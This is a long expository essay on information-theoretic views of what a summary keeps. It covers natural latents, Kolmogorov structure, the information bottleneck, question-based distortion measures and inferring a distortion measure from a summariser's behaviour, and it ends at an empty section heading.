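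None of this proves that different minds will use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it suits a system with limited capacity that has to predict one thing from another. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it suits a system that cannot rely on any single input. As evidence that concepts converge, they cite similarities between neural networks, and they argue that babies could not learn new words from a handful of examples without having already singled out the likely meanings.

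### Who divides the world into variables?

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on a way to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. They usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separate in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require it.

The assumption matters a lot. If X₁ and X₂ are two copies of one coin toss, the toss is a natural latent. The same system can also be described by X₁ and whether the copies match. They always match, so the second variable is constant and gives no information about the toss. The redundancy is gone, although the new description contains the same information as the old one.

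How we divide a report can also determine whether a fact in it is redundant. The date of the accident is redundant if we divide the report into paragraphs, but it may not be if we put every mention of the date into one part and everything else into another. Even without such rearrangements, the division affects how much the theorem can guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell find that treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observations gives a poor bound on the error, and that treating them as two blocks of 500 should give a much better one.

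Chan, Lang and Jenner counted this dependence on the choice of variables among the main limitations of the programme. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics makes one way of dividing up the world strongly preferred. Nobody perceives a mixture of five distant patches of space as one variable, and how we describe each patch doesn't change the information it shares with others. His critics were not convinced. Physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which is a reasonable choice of variables but not a local one.

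Wentworth's reply is stronger for a gas than for a document, because a writer decides what to put in each paragraph and what to repeat, while nobody arranged the molecules for a reader. A structure that depends on those paragraphs belongs to the text, but it partly records the writer's judgement of importance. The division into variables also serves some of the same purpose as the weights in Blumson's account of similarity, since it rules out artificial groupings that would otherwise count as much as natural ones.

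### Encoding, finite distances and experiments

Two people can have the same information in forms that neither can convert into the other's. Some functions, such as those used in cryptography, are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's concepts were a scrambled version of Alice's, the two sets would be equivalent under information theory, even though no one could translate between them in a lifetime. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore wanted a theory of how minds represent abstractions as well as what information the abstractions contain, and Wentworth agreed. The 2025 theorem still concerns translation in principle, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work out for themselves which words refer to which latents.

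Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the Telephone Theorem describes an infinite limit, whereas useful abstractions apply at moderate distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone beside the machine but has no detectable effect in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and later said the finite case was harder than he had expected. *Natural Latents* partly answers the objection, because its theorems cover a finite number of observations and bound the error.

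There was little experimental evidence in 2023. Chan, Lang and Jenner quote Wentworth's account of two unpublished attempts. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but it "basically did not work". A more local calculation on a network that generates images worked quite well. Wentworth responded to the complaint about experiments by saying that he ran them when they would help him find the right theory, and that he was not trying to produce a defensible proof.

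His critics Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched a test with images of handwritten digits. A program would search for the smallest latent variable that makes the pixels independent of one another. If the hypothesis is right, that variable should correspond roughly to the digit and the handwriting style. Someone who already knows that the digit is a six and how it is written should learn little about the bottom half of the image from seeing the top. They warned that the plan had serious problems, including the difficulty of interpreting whatever variable the program found.

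### Structure in a single string

All the results so far require a probability distribution for the source. In the 1970s Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to define the structure of a single string without one. He started from what is now called Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x.

We can describe a string in two stages, by first specifying a set S that contains it and then saying which member of the set it is. The second stage takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the shortest possible second stage when the first has a budget of α bits:

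h(α) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

Suppose x records 1,000 tosses with 900 heads in no particular order. With very few bits, we can specify only the set of all records of 1,000 tosses, and picking out x from that set takes 1,000 bits. About 20 bits, plus a fixed overhead, are enough to add that there were 900 heads, and picking out x then takes only 464. Using more bits to narrow the set further reduces the bits needed to pick out x by no more than the number added. The set of records with 900 heads is the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic of x. It captures all of the string's regularities, and the remaining 464 bits are noise.

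This definition uses no distortion measure or list of variables. But it has practical drawbacks, because no program can calculate K(x) for every string, and changing the programming language can shift the value by a constant that may be large compared with a short text.

It also separates structure from noise in a way that few summarisers would want. In a railway accident report, the regularities are English spelling, English grammar and the usual form of such reports. Whether the brake or the signal failed may be a single bit that no rule predicts. That bit would then count as noise, although it is probably the first thing a summary should include.

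### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used compression to argue that patterns are real, while leaving observers some freedom. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that data contain a pattern if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them bit by bit, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

He illustrates this with a row of black bars printed with different amounts of random noise. In a frame of 900 dots, describing the bars takes few bits, and the rest of the description identifies the dots that break the pattern. This takes about 422 bits if 10 percent of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25 percent are. At 50 percent it takes the full 900, so the description is no shorter than a list of every dot, and the pattern is no longer there.

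An observer can also describe the bars and ignore the exceptions. Dennett's example is again the Game of Life, where small groups of cells called gliders move across the grid. Someone who predicts the grid by tracking gliders does far less work than someone who calculates every cell, but will make mistakes when a glider runs into stray debris. The observer decides how many mistakes to accept in return for less work. In terms of rate-distortion theory, the data determine which combinations of rate and error are possible, and the observer chooses among them.

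Dennett went further and allowed that two observers might follow different patterns in the same data. Each would dismiss as noise some of what the other predicted, and both could make money betting on their predictions. He thought the same could be true of two people who explain someone's behaviour by different sets of beliefs, and that there need be no deeper fact about which of them was right. Both patterns would be real, but the observers would make different mistakes, so choosing between the patterns would mean deciding which mistakes mattered more.

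## The view that the reader's purpose sets the distortion measure

Dennett's two observers could follow different patterns because they could tolerate different mistakes. On the third view, the distortion measure likewise depends on which mistakes the reader can tolerate. The reader's purpose determines how much each omission matters, and a summariser can apply that measure well or badly.

In Shannon's 1948 theory, the last part of a communication system is the destination, "the person (or thing) for whom the message is intended". He expected savings from the nature of the destination as well as from the statistics of the source. He wrote that the ear and brain implicitly determine an evaluation of sound. He also noted that experiments had shown the ear to be relatively insensitive to phase (the relative timing of the waves that make up a sound), with a roughly logarithmic sensitivity to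 amplitude and frequency. An engineer can therefore use fewer bits to encode phase.

In the same sentence, Shannon corrected "an evaluation" to "a number of evaluations". Someone taking down a telephone message needs only the words, so the proportion of misunderstood words is a suitable measure. The same person at a concert needs a different measure. They can hear only some of the losses, and which of those matter depends on what they are listening for.

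Shannon defined the rate of a continuous source only relative to an evaluation of this kind. For white noise of power Q in a band of W hertz, the rate is W log₂(Q/N) bits per second, where N is the mean squared error the recipient will accept. If the recipient accepts an error of only a sixteenth of the signal's power instead of a quarter, the rate doubles from 2W to 4W bits per second.

### Replacing the cost table with a relevance variable

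Shannon left it to experiment to find the recipient's evaluation. Tishby and colleagues, who objected to choosing a distortion function arbitrarily, proposed to derive it from a relevance variable Y, which is whatever the reader wants to learn from the text. Their method, the information bottleneck, requires the joint probabilities p(t,y) of texts and values of Y. The summariser sees only the text, so the summary can reveal nothing about Y that the text does not. The best summariser minimises

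L = I(S;T) − β I(S;Y)

The first term is the rate and the second rewards information about Y, with β again setting the trade-off between them.

No distortion measure appears in L, but one follows from it. Someone who has read text t assigns probabilities p(y|t) to the possible values of Y. Someone who has read only summary s has to average over all the texts that might have produced it, which gives p(y|s) = Σₜ p(t|s) p(y|t). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the second set of probabilities falls short of the first:

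D(t,s) = Σ p(y|t) log₂ [ p(y|t) / p(y|s) ], summed over the values of Y

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a railway operator was at fault, and would put the probability at 80 percent after reading the full accident report. If a summary leaves the insurer at 60 percent, the divergence is 0.13 bits. It rises to 0.28 bits at 50 percent and 1.2 bits at 20 percent. Omitting a witness's name adds nothing to the divergence if the name has no bearing on fault.

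Averaged over all texts and summaries, the divergence is exactly the information about Y that the summary loses:

I(T;Y) − I(S;Y) = Σ p(t) q(s|t) D(t,s)

This holds because I(T;Y) is the average of log₂[p(y|t)/p(y)] and I(S;Y) is the average of log₂[p(y|s)/p(y)], so p(y) cancels when we subtract. The summariser cannot change I(T;Y), so minimising L is the same as minimising I(S;T) plus β times the average divergence. This is the quantity F from the derivation of the optimal summariser, with D in place of d. With D in nats, the solution is the same exponential rule.

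D depends on p(y|s), which depends on the summariser's own rule. The earlier derivation still works because, for any given rule, those probabilities minimise the average divergence, so a slight change in them has no first-order effect on the total. Tishby and colleagues remark that the divergence "emerged" from the minimisation although they had not assumed it.

Tishby and colleagues' algorithm adds a step to the Blahut–Arimoto procedure to update the reader's probabilities p(y|s). They prove that the algorithm converges, but not that the solution is unique, so different starting points may lead to different summarisers.

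### What the data settle

With this approach, nobody has to write a table of distortions. An insurer with an archive of accident reports and the court's finding in each case could estimate p(t,y) and use it to calculate the distortion from every omission. Two reports that imply the same probability of fault could share a summary, however different their wording.

The method is also related to Fisher's sufficient statistics. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) notes that if the summary must keep all the information the text contains about Y, the problem becomes finding a minimal sufficient statistic. The bottleneck extends this to summaries too short to keep all of that information.

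The data do not determine which variable should be Y. For natural language, Tishby and colleagues suggest parts of speech as Y for checking grammar, and the dictionary senses of ambiguous words for retrieving information. The insurer's archive may also record the cause of each accident and the compensation paid. Using each as Y would lead to different summaries of the same reports, and no statistic of the archive shows which one the insurer ought to care about. The value of β is also a choice. Tishby and colleagues say there is "no single right solution" to the trade-off.

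A defender of the third view can reply that the reader makes these choices, so they are not arbitrary. The reply works when an identifiable reader has a definite question.

### Why this divergence?

A reader who has chosen Y might still want to measure losses in some other way. Harremoës and Tishby (2007), in *The Information Bottleneck Revisited or How to Choose a Good Distortion Measure*, treat the bottleneck as rate-distortion theory with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its distortion measure. They show that this version has some properties that no other divergence gives, and call the method unique in that sense. Anyone who needs those properties has a reason to prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but a reader's purpose may not require them.

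*Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) describes the bottleneck as a rate-distortion problem with a remote source, meaning that the encoder never observes the quantity of interest directly. In this description, the remaining choice is which loss to use. The logarithmic loss, which penalises a reader by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, produces the standard bottleneck, while other losses produce different problems.

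In the report with two facts, the difference can change the summary. Suppose the reader will ask one question, which is about A with probability 0.75 and about B with probability 0.25, and let Y be the question together with its correct answer. A full bit about A then provides 0.75 bits of information about Y, and a full bit about B provides 0.25. For any β between 4/3 and 4, the bottleneck keeps A whole and drops B, because only for A is β times the information about Y greater than the one bit added to the rate.

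If the reader instead counts wrong answers, the average penalties are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, the original weights of 3 and 1 divided by four. The best block scheme at one bit per report then gives B about a fifth of the bit. Over a long run of reports, moving the first hundredth of a bit from A to B cuts B's error rate from 50 percent to about 44 percent and raises A's from zero to only about 0.1 percent. So even with the same questions, the best summary depends on whether the reader wants accurate probabilities or few mistakes.

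### Importance relative to what the reader knows

In research on automatic summarisation, Peyrard (2019), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, put the reader into the definition of importance. Peyrard treats a text as a probability distribution over semantic units, which are atomic pieces of information. Let D be the distribution for the document, S for the summary and K for the reader's background knowledge, where a high probability means that the reader knows the unit well. The theory has three components:

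- Redundancy is low when the summary spreads its probability over many units. Apart from a constant, it equals Σ S(ω) log S(ω).
- Relevance is high when the summary concentrates on units that are frequent in the document. It equals Σ S(ω) log D(ω).
- Informativeness is high when the summary concentrates on units that the reader does not know. It equals −Σ S(ω) log K(ω).

Peyrard then asks how important each unit is. Importance should rise with the unit's frequency in the document and fall with the reader's familiarity with it. Peyrard also requires the information measures of the two to add up, and the importance of all the units to sum to 1. The only functions that meet these requirements have the form

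importance of ω = D(ω)^α / (C · K(ω)^γ)

where C makes the total 1, and α and γ set the strength of relevance and informativeness. The best summary is the one whose distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from this target. That is equivalent to maximising α times relevance plus γ times informativeness, minus redundancy.

Suppose a document mentions A and B equally often and α = γ = 1. If a reader's background knowledge gives A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25, the importance of A is 25 percent and that of B is 75 percent. For a reader with the opposite background, these percentages are reversed, even though the document is the same.

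Peyrard uses K to represent queries and personal interests as well as knowledge, by giving a low probability to the units related to them. An expert on brakes who wants to read about brakes would therefore have a K that makes them look ignorant of the subject. K then works as a list of weights that somebody still has to supply.

Peyrard compared the formula's scores with human assessors' content scores for summaries by more than 50 systems in each of two competitions. The units were words, and α and γ were both 1. On ordinary summaries, the formula's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.294, compared with 0.225 for the best existing measure. On updates, meant for someone who had already read ten earlier articles, it was 0.211, compared with 0.205.

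The larger gain provides little evidence about background knowledge. For ordinary summaries, Peyrard gave every word in the source documents the same probability in K, so a word's importance depended only on how often it appeared in them. The update task was the only one in which K described what a reader had seen, and the gain there was small. Peyrard cautions that words are a crude stand-in for units of meaning and that the choice of K was rather arbitrary.

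### Whether the reader's decision survives

Another approach is to test a summary by what someone does with it. *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an adviser briefing a politician. The briefing succeeds if the politician makes the same decisions they would have made after reading the original documents. Formally, a task is a function c that assigns an outcome c(T) to each text T, and the summariser's error rate is the probability that the outcome predicted from the summary differs from c(T).

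The task is usually unknown when someone writes the summary, so Darrin and colleagues look for a measure that suits any task. They prove that the error rate of the best predictor lies between two limits that depend on the mutual information I(T;S). The upper limit is 1 − κ exp(I(T;S)), where the constant κ does not depend on the summaries. The lower limit comes from inverting the task's rate-distortion function. As the mutual information increases, the upper limit falls and the lower limit never rises.

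We still need to know the reader's purpose, as the two-fact report shows. "Keep A" and "keep B" each carry one bit about the report, so for any given task the same limits apply to both. On a question about A, the first summary has an error rate of zero and the second 50 percent. The limits have to allow for both error rates, so they cannot help us choose between the summaries. Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that limits which hold for every task may be loose.

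They estimated mutual information from embeddings of news articles and summaries. They then ran four automatic classifiers on both, including one for sentiment and one for emotion, and checked how often the labels agreed. Mutual information correlated with this agreement at 0.56 to 0.63, depending on the task. BERTScore, an older measure of the similarity between two texts, did slightly better on three tasks and clearly better on the other, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.75. Mutual information better predicted whether the embeddings of text and summary were similar, at 0.81 against 0.61, though it was itself computed from embeddings.

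A measure trained on people's judgements of whether a summary contains the main ideas was a weaker guide to three of the four tasks, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.38. It reached 0.60 on the fourth, classifying policy. Darrin and colleagues suspect that flaws in the trained measure may explain the lower correlations. The third view would also predict them, since a reader who judges main ideas in general is not trying to preserve the label a sentiment classifier would assign.

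### Questions as a distortion measure

If the reader's purpose is to answer questions, we can write the distortion measure directly. Let w(x) be the probability that the reader asks question x, and let ℓ be the penalty when the answer from the summary differs from the answer from the text:

d(t,s) = Σ w(x) ℓ(answer to x from t, answer to x from s), summed over the questions

Facts that nobody asks about have no weight in the measure. The measure changes if the probabilities of the questions change, even if the documents and the penalty for a wrong answer stay the same.

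Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech (2025), in *Chain of Summaries*, built a summariser that works in roughly this way. A language model writes a first summary of a document, along with a set of questions and answers about the document. It then tries to answer some of the questions from the summary alone. It receives the document again with the current summary and some of the questions it failed, and revises the summary to cover them. After up to ten rounds, a second group of questions determines which version to keep, and a third group, not used in revision or selection, provides the final score. The model can consult the original in every round and so can restore what an earlier version left out, which means the method is not iterated summarisation in the sense used here, despite its name.

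On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with supporting documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 with these summaries, 0.73 with ordinary one-step summaries and 0.76 with the full documents. The score measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Two smaller models also improved, Llama 3.2 from 0.52 to 0.62 and Qwen 2.5 from 0.48 to 0.60. On SQuAD, where the answers are phrases from a particular passage, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.27 with either kind of summary.

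No summary can contain more information about the answers than its document, so the summaries must have scored higher than the documents because the model made better use of about 170 tokens than of more than 11,000. The theory does not account for this because it assumes a reader who draws every correct inference from a text. The high score for one-step summaries also suggests that the model may have answered some questions from memory. Brach and colleagues estimate that one such summary, of an article on Sherlock Holmes, lacks 85 percent of the specific facts.

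The same article shows how the questions affect the content. The one-step summary says who created Holmes, when he first appeared and how influential he has been. After revision to help with specific questions, it also gives his estimated birth year, the real person who inspired him and the actor who played him in Guy Ritchie's films.

The prompt asked only for questions that "target important information from the text", so the model's own judgement of importance determined w(x). The model asked who created Holmes and where he lived, while people writing for TriviaQA asked what hat he is associated with and who was Moriarty's second in command. Replacing the model's questions with human ones made almost no difference to the final score on TriviaQA (0.79 instead of 0.80), so the model's judgement was a good enough substitute on this test. But TriviaQA readers want trivia, and the result does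 not show that the same questions would suit an insurer or a historian.

### When the purpose leaves a choice open

An instruction such as "summarise this accident report for the insurer in 100 words" rules out many summaries but leaves open whether the weather or the driver's experience should get the last ten words. In Peyrard's theory, the entropy of the importance distribution measures how much remains open. If one unit has nearly all the importance, the entropy is low and there are few good summaries. If four units share the importance equally, the entropy is two bits and many summaries are equally good by the reader's own standard.

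In the formula for the optimal summariser, two summaries of a text with the same distortion have equal exponential factors, so the ratio of their probabilities is the ratio of their summary priors. Suppose one summary mentions the weather and the other does not. If the summariser is ten times as likely to produce the first as the second across reports in general, it will also be ten times as likely to produce it for this text. Raising β does not favour either summary, because β magnifies differences in distortion and these two have the same distortion.

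Something other than the current purpose must supply that preference. A model trained on news highlights learns what editors put in them, and a model that developers adjust using people's ratings learns what the raters liked. When the instructions don't cover something, as with the questions about Holmes, the model uses its defaults. Darrin and colleagues found that summaries of news articles carried much less information about the articles when the summariser was trained on scientific or medical papers than when it was trained on news. This may be partly due to a lack of skill, but it fits the idea that summarisers keep habits learned from one kind of text when they summarise another.

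On the third view, a summariser's habit can be a mistake when it conflicts with the reader's purpose, for instance if the insurer asks about fault and gets a paragraph about the weather. When two summaries serve the purpose equally well, choosing either one is not a mistake, because both fully meet the reader's standard. The choice between them reflects some other standard.

### Who owns an inherited measure?

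A defender of the third view can answer that the other standard also comes from readers' purposes. Editors chose highlights for newspaper readers, and raters judged summaries by what they wanted to know. The model would then be applying a mixture of other people's measures, to cases they don't quite fit, rather than a measure of its own.

This is a reasonable account of where the measure came from, but that is a poor guide to whose measure it is. According to Tishby and colleagues' work on speech, listeners also acquire part of their weighting early in life. If a weighting learned from others still belonged to those others, few people would have a distortion measure of their own.

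Peyrard's proposals for learning K from human judgements raise a further difficulty. Fitting K to one person's judgements over many topics would describe that person, while fitting it to many people's judgements would describe what people know on average, which may not match what any one of them knows. A model that learned from thousands of raters may likewise act on a compromise that none of them would recognise as their own purpose.

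A better test, taken from Goodman's airport example, is whether any of the weighting stays the same when the task changes. Suppose an editor who trained at a tabloid, where every story opened with the victim's age, now summarises accident reports for an insurer. If the editor drops the ages on learning that the insurer needs only the cause, the weighting belonged to the old job. If the ages keep appearing in summaries for insurers, engineers and historians, the weighting now belongs to the editor, even though the editor learned it at the tabloid.

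## Whether a distortion measure can be read off from summaries

The tabloid editor may never have stated a weighting, so we can only infer from the summaries whether the editor kept it after changing jobs. The derivation of the optimal summariser used a distortion measure to calculate the probability of each summary. A theorem from communication engineering lets an analyst recover the measure from those probabilities, if the analyst knows the source distribution and assumes that the summariser is optimal.

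### The inverse theorem

Engineers usually choose a distortion measure first and then look for the best code. Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003), in *To Code, or Not to Code*, instead fixed the source and the behaviour of the system, and asked which distortion measures would make that behaviour optimal. Their Lemma 4 applies to any summariser whose summaries carry some information about the text. Such a summariser has the lowest possible rate for its average distortion exactly when

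d(t,s) = −c ln p(t|s) + d₀(t)

Here p(t|s) is the probability that the original was t, given the summary s. The constant c can be any positive number, and d₀ any function of the text alone. By this measure, a summary has low distortion for a text if it makes that text a likely original. Gastpar and colleagues trace the result to a textbook by Imre Csiszár and János Körner, where it appears as a problem without a proof.

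One half follows from the rule for the optimal summariser, q(s|t) = q(s) exp(−β d(t,s)) / Z(t). By Bayes' theorem, p(t|s) = p(t) q(s|t) / q(s). Substituting the rule gives p(t|s) = p(t) exp(−β d(t,s)) / Z(t), and taking logarithms gives

d(t,s) = −(1/β) ln p(t|s) + (1/β) ln[p(t)/Z(t)]

The last term depends only on the text, so it is d₀(t), and c is 1/β. Taking the logarithm of Shannon's exponential rule from 1948 gives the same formula, but he took the distortion function as given and wanted to calculate the rate.

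The other half says that the formula makes any informative summariser optimal. In an earlier version of the paper, Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2001) prove this by comparing the summariser with a rival whose average distortion is no higher. The rival's rate is the average of ln[r(t|s)/p(t)], where r(t|s) is the probability of each text given the rival's summary. Replacing r(t|s) with the original summariser's p(t|s) cannot raise that average, because the difference is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are never negative. By the formula, the new average equals a constant minus the rival's distortion divided by c, and the original summariser's rate equals the same constant minus its own distortion divided by c. Since the rival's distortion is no higher, its rate cannot be lower.

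The penalty d₀(t) depends only on the text, so it cannot affect which summary the summariser chooses. We can set it so that the best summary s* of each text has zero distortion. Any other summary s then has distortion c ln[p(t|s*)/p(t|s)].

### What the theorem assumes

Lemma 4 covers discrete alphabets, which is no restriction for texts and summaries made of letters. The other assumptions matter more.

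In the theorem, rate is mutual information, but most real summarisers work to a word limit. Suppose two facts are equally important, but one takes three words to state and the other takes thirty. A writer limited to twenty words will keep the short one. An analyst who ignored the word limit would conclude that the writer thought the short fact was more important.

The summaries also have to carry some information. A summariser that writes the same sentence for every report has a rate of zero, which is the lowest possible whatever the distortion measure, so its behaviour rules out almost no distortion measures.

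A summariser that never makes a certain mistake causes the opposite problem. If it always reports fact A correctly, p(t|s) is zero for every summary that gets A wrong, and the formula makes the penalty infinite. But an analyst who sees a thousand summaries without a mistake about A cannot tell whether the error rate is zero or one in a thousand, and a rate of one in a thousand would imply a penalty of only 6.9 (with c = 1). The penalty is also undefined for any summary that the summariser never writes, because p(t|s) is then undefined.

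### Recovering the weights of two facts

Suppose an analyst has the summaries of the two-fact report at β = 1 but has lost the weights. All reports and summaries are equally likely, so p(t|s) equals q(s|t). An entirely correct summary has a probability of 69.6 percent, while summaries that are wrong about B, about A and about both have probabilities of 25.6, 3.5 and 1.3 percent. The analyst divides the first probability by each of the other three and takes logarithms, which gives penalties of 1 for a mistake about B, 3 for a mistake about A and 4 for both. This recovers both weights and shows that the penalties add up, since 4 is 3 plus 1.

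The error rates of 4.7 percent for A and 26.9 percent for B give the same result, because the log odds of being right are 3 for A and 1 for B.

These numbers assume that c is 1, which the analyst cannot confirm from the summaries. A summariser with weights of 6 and 2 and a β of ½ would write the same ones. The analyst can conclude that a mistake about A is three times as serious as one about B, but not how serious either is compared with using one more bit.

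### Mistaking frequency for importance

The analyst needs the source distribution to calculate p(t|s). Suppose a summariser reports a single yes/no fact and gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever answer is correct. The table shows the penalties the formula attributes to this summariser at different frequencies of "yes", with c = 1.

| Reports in which the answer is "yes" | Penalty for reporting "no" as "yes" | Penalty for reporting "yes" as "no" |
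|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 3.71 | 0.68 |
| 99% | 4.31 | 0.09 |

In the second row, the summariser writes "yes" for 82 of every 100 reports, and the true answer is "no" for one of those. It writes "no" for the other 18, and half of those are correct. The probability that the true answer is "no" is 50 percent after a summary of "no" and about 1.2 percent after a summary of "yes". The first probability is 41 times the second, and the logarithm of 41 is 3.71. The same calculation for a true "yes" gives 0.68.

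The summariser behaves identically in all three rows. The penalties differ because an optimal summariser favours the common answer, and this one does not. If "yes" is common and the summariser still reports nine out of ten "no" answers correctly, the formula can fit that behaviour only with a high penalty for missing a "no".

An analyst who assumes the wrong frequencies will therefore attribute the wrong priorities to the summariser. Take the optimal summariser that gave A a weight of 3 when A was "yes" in nine reports out of ten. It reports a "no" as "yes" about 45 percent of the time and a "yes" as "no" only 0.3 percent of the time. If the analyst thinks the two answers are equally common, the formula gives a penalty of 1.17 for a false "yes" and 4.83 for a false "no". The analyst would conclude that the summariser penalises a false "no" about four times as heavily as a false "yes", when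 it penalises them equally.

Part of the measure does not depend on the source. In each row of the table, the two penalties add up to 4.39. More generally, for any two texts t and t′ and any two summaries s and s′,

ln [ q(s|t) q(s′|t′) / ( q(s′|t) q(s|t′) ) ] = β [ d(t,s′) + d(t′,s) − d(t,s) − d(t′,s′) ]

The summary priors cancel on the left, so the analyst doesn't need to know how common the texts are. For the summariser with a weight of 3 on A, the calculation correctly gives a total of 6 for the two kinds of mistake, but it does not show how to divide that total between them. An analyst who has reason to think the two mistakes are equally serious can divide it in half, but that judgement about importance does not come from the summaries.

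For ordinary documents, the right source distribution may be unclear. A newspaper's archive gives the frequencies for only that newspaper. A language model may have adapted to its training data, which few outsiders have seen, and its users may give it quite different texts.

### Is it trivial to name a measure?

If every informative summariser is optimal for some distortion measure, attributing one to a summariser may only be another way of listing its summaries. Two examples by Gastpar and colleagues support this objection. In the first, a receiver rescales a signal that has passed through a noisy channel. If it uses the wrong scale, for instance by returning everything at half volume, its squared error is larger than necessary. The formula still gives a measure for which the receiver is optimal, a "weighted" squared error that treats half volume as correct, so a fault in the equipment looks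 like a preference.

In Gastpar and colleagues' second example, the signal and the noise both follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The formula gives the absolute error plus a complicated correction. They say there is no straightforward answer to whether this measure is practically meaningful, and that answering would require considering the physical objectives.

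How far the objection goes depends on how many adjustable numbers the measure has. With four reports and four summaries, a summariser's behaviour has twelve independent probabilities, three for each report. A measure that can assign any penalty to any pair also has twelve adjustable numbers, once the best summary of each report has a penalty of zero, so it will always fit. But a measure with one penalty for A and one for B has only two, and in the example these reproduce all twelve probabilities. They would not have done so if the summariser had treated two mistakes in one summary as far worse than the two separate penalties added together.

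A measure can also fail when the length changes. Suppose an analyst finds weights of 3 for A and 1 for B, then asks for longer summaries. Errors about B fall from 26.9 to 11.9 percent, so the log odds for B have doubled, and β must have doubled too. The log odds for A should then rise from 3 to 6, and its errors should fall from 4.7 percent to about 0.25 percent. If they fall only to 2 percent, the weights were wrong or were not the same at both lengths.

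A stricter test is whether the apparent measure predicts how the summariser handles new texts. The summariser with a 10 percent error rate seemed to treat both mistakes as equally serious when the two answers were equally common. An optimal summariser with those penalties and the same β would stop writing "no" once "yes" was correct in nine reports out of ten. If the actual summariser keeps the same error rates, the prediction is wrong. Changing β would not correct it, because the new summaries imply unequal penalties at any β.

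So the objection is correct about a measure that an analyst fits to one set of summaries and never uses again. But if the measure also predicts summaries of other lengths and of other texts, it gives us information that the first set did not.

### Preferences and competence

Even successful predictions don't show whether the summariser cares about the facts it keeps. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general problem of working out what people want from what they do. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases.

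"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, does not work here because some of the simplest are absurd. For a summariser, one such explanation is that it has no preferences and just writes what it writes. Another is that its only goal for each text is to write the very summary it does write. A third is that it hates that summary more than any other and always does what it hates most. None of these takes much more to describe than the behaviour itself, and any explanation has to contain at least that much. The argument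 depends on a reasonable measure of simplicity, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

They also show that reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Suppose a summariser always keeps fact A. Its reward function may favour telling readers about A, and its planner may be good at maximising reward. Or its reward function may penalise telling them about A, and its planner may be so bad that it always does so anyway. Both explanations predict the same summaries at every length and for every source, so neither of the tests above could distinguish them.

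Lemma 4 avoids the problem by assuming that the summariser is optimal, which fixes the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that observation alone cannot supply them. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions.

We can easily assume that a summariser does not always defeat its own aims, but we may still not know whether it left out B because it thought B unimportant or because it misunderstood the report. If we asked it about B directly, a correct answer would show that it could have included B, though it might have understood the question better than it understood the report.

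### Inferring costs from perceptual mistakes

Experiments on perception provide the best evidence that a measure recovered from behaviour can make correct predictions. In *Rate-distortion theory and human perception*, Sims (2016) modelled perception as keeping the expected loss from mistakes low when the senses can transmit only limited information. He applied the model to visual working memory and to stimulus-identification tasks.

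In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), Sims inferred the distortion measure from people's mistakes. He used published identification experiments on tastes, colours, line lengths, musical timbres and several other kinds of stimulus. In each trial, the experimenter picks a stimulus at random from a set and the participant names it. How often people give each answer to each stimulus corresponds to q(s|t). The experimenter chooses how often each stimulus appears, so the source distribution is known.

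Across nine experiments, the inferred costs reproduced the pattern of confusions with a typical error of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some set of costs will fit any informative pattern (Lemma 4). Sims put more weight on whether the theory made predictions that rival theories did not.

One prediction concerned consonants that participants heard through six levels of white noise. Sims assumed that noise reduces the information people receive but does not change how serious each confusion is. Under that assumption, the theory predicts how steeply the frequency of confusions should fall as their seriousness rises, without fitting any further parameters. The slopes in the data closely matched the predictions. This test is similar to inferring a summariser's weights at one length and predicting its errors at another.

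Another experiment asked people to judge the loudness of tones, with points for correct answers that they could exchange for money. One condition penalised all mistakes equally, and the other penalised overestimates more than underestimates. The penalties that Sims inferred were symmetrical in the first condition and clearly lopsided in the second, so the method detected a real change in how mistakes were penalised.

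Defenders of the third view could also cite the loudness experiment. The same people weighted errors differently when the experimenter changed the payments, so at least part of what Sims recovered came from the task. An analyst who had seen only the second condition might have described these people as unusually afraid of overestimating.

Sims also tested JPEG compression, whose algorithm explicitly keeps the broad features of a picture more accurately than the fine detail. He treated the changes it made to pixels as confusions, and found that they became exponentially rarer as their severity, by the algorithm's own weighting, increased. He took the distortion measure from the algorithm and did not try to recover it from the pictures. More recently, *A compressed code for memory discrimination* adapted a published algorithm for inferring a loss function from compression, and applied it to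 models of memory that compress similar images.

### What language models keep in short summaries

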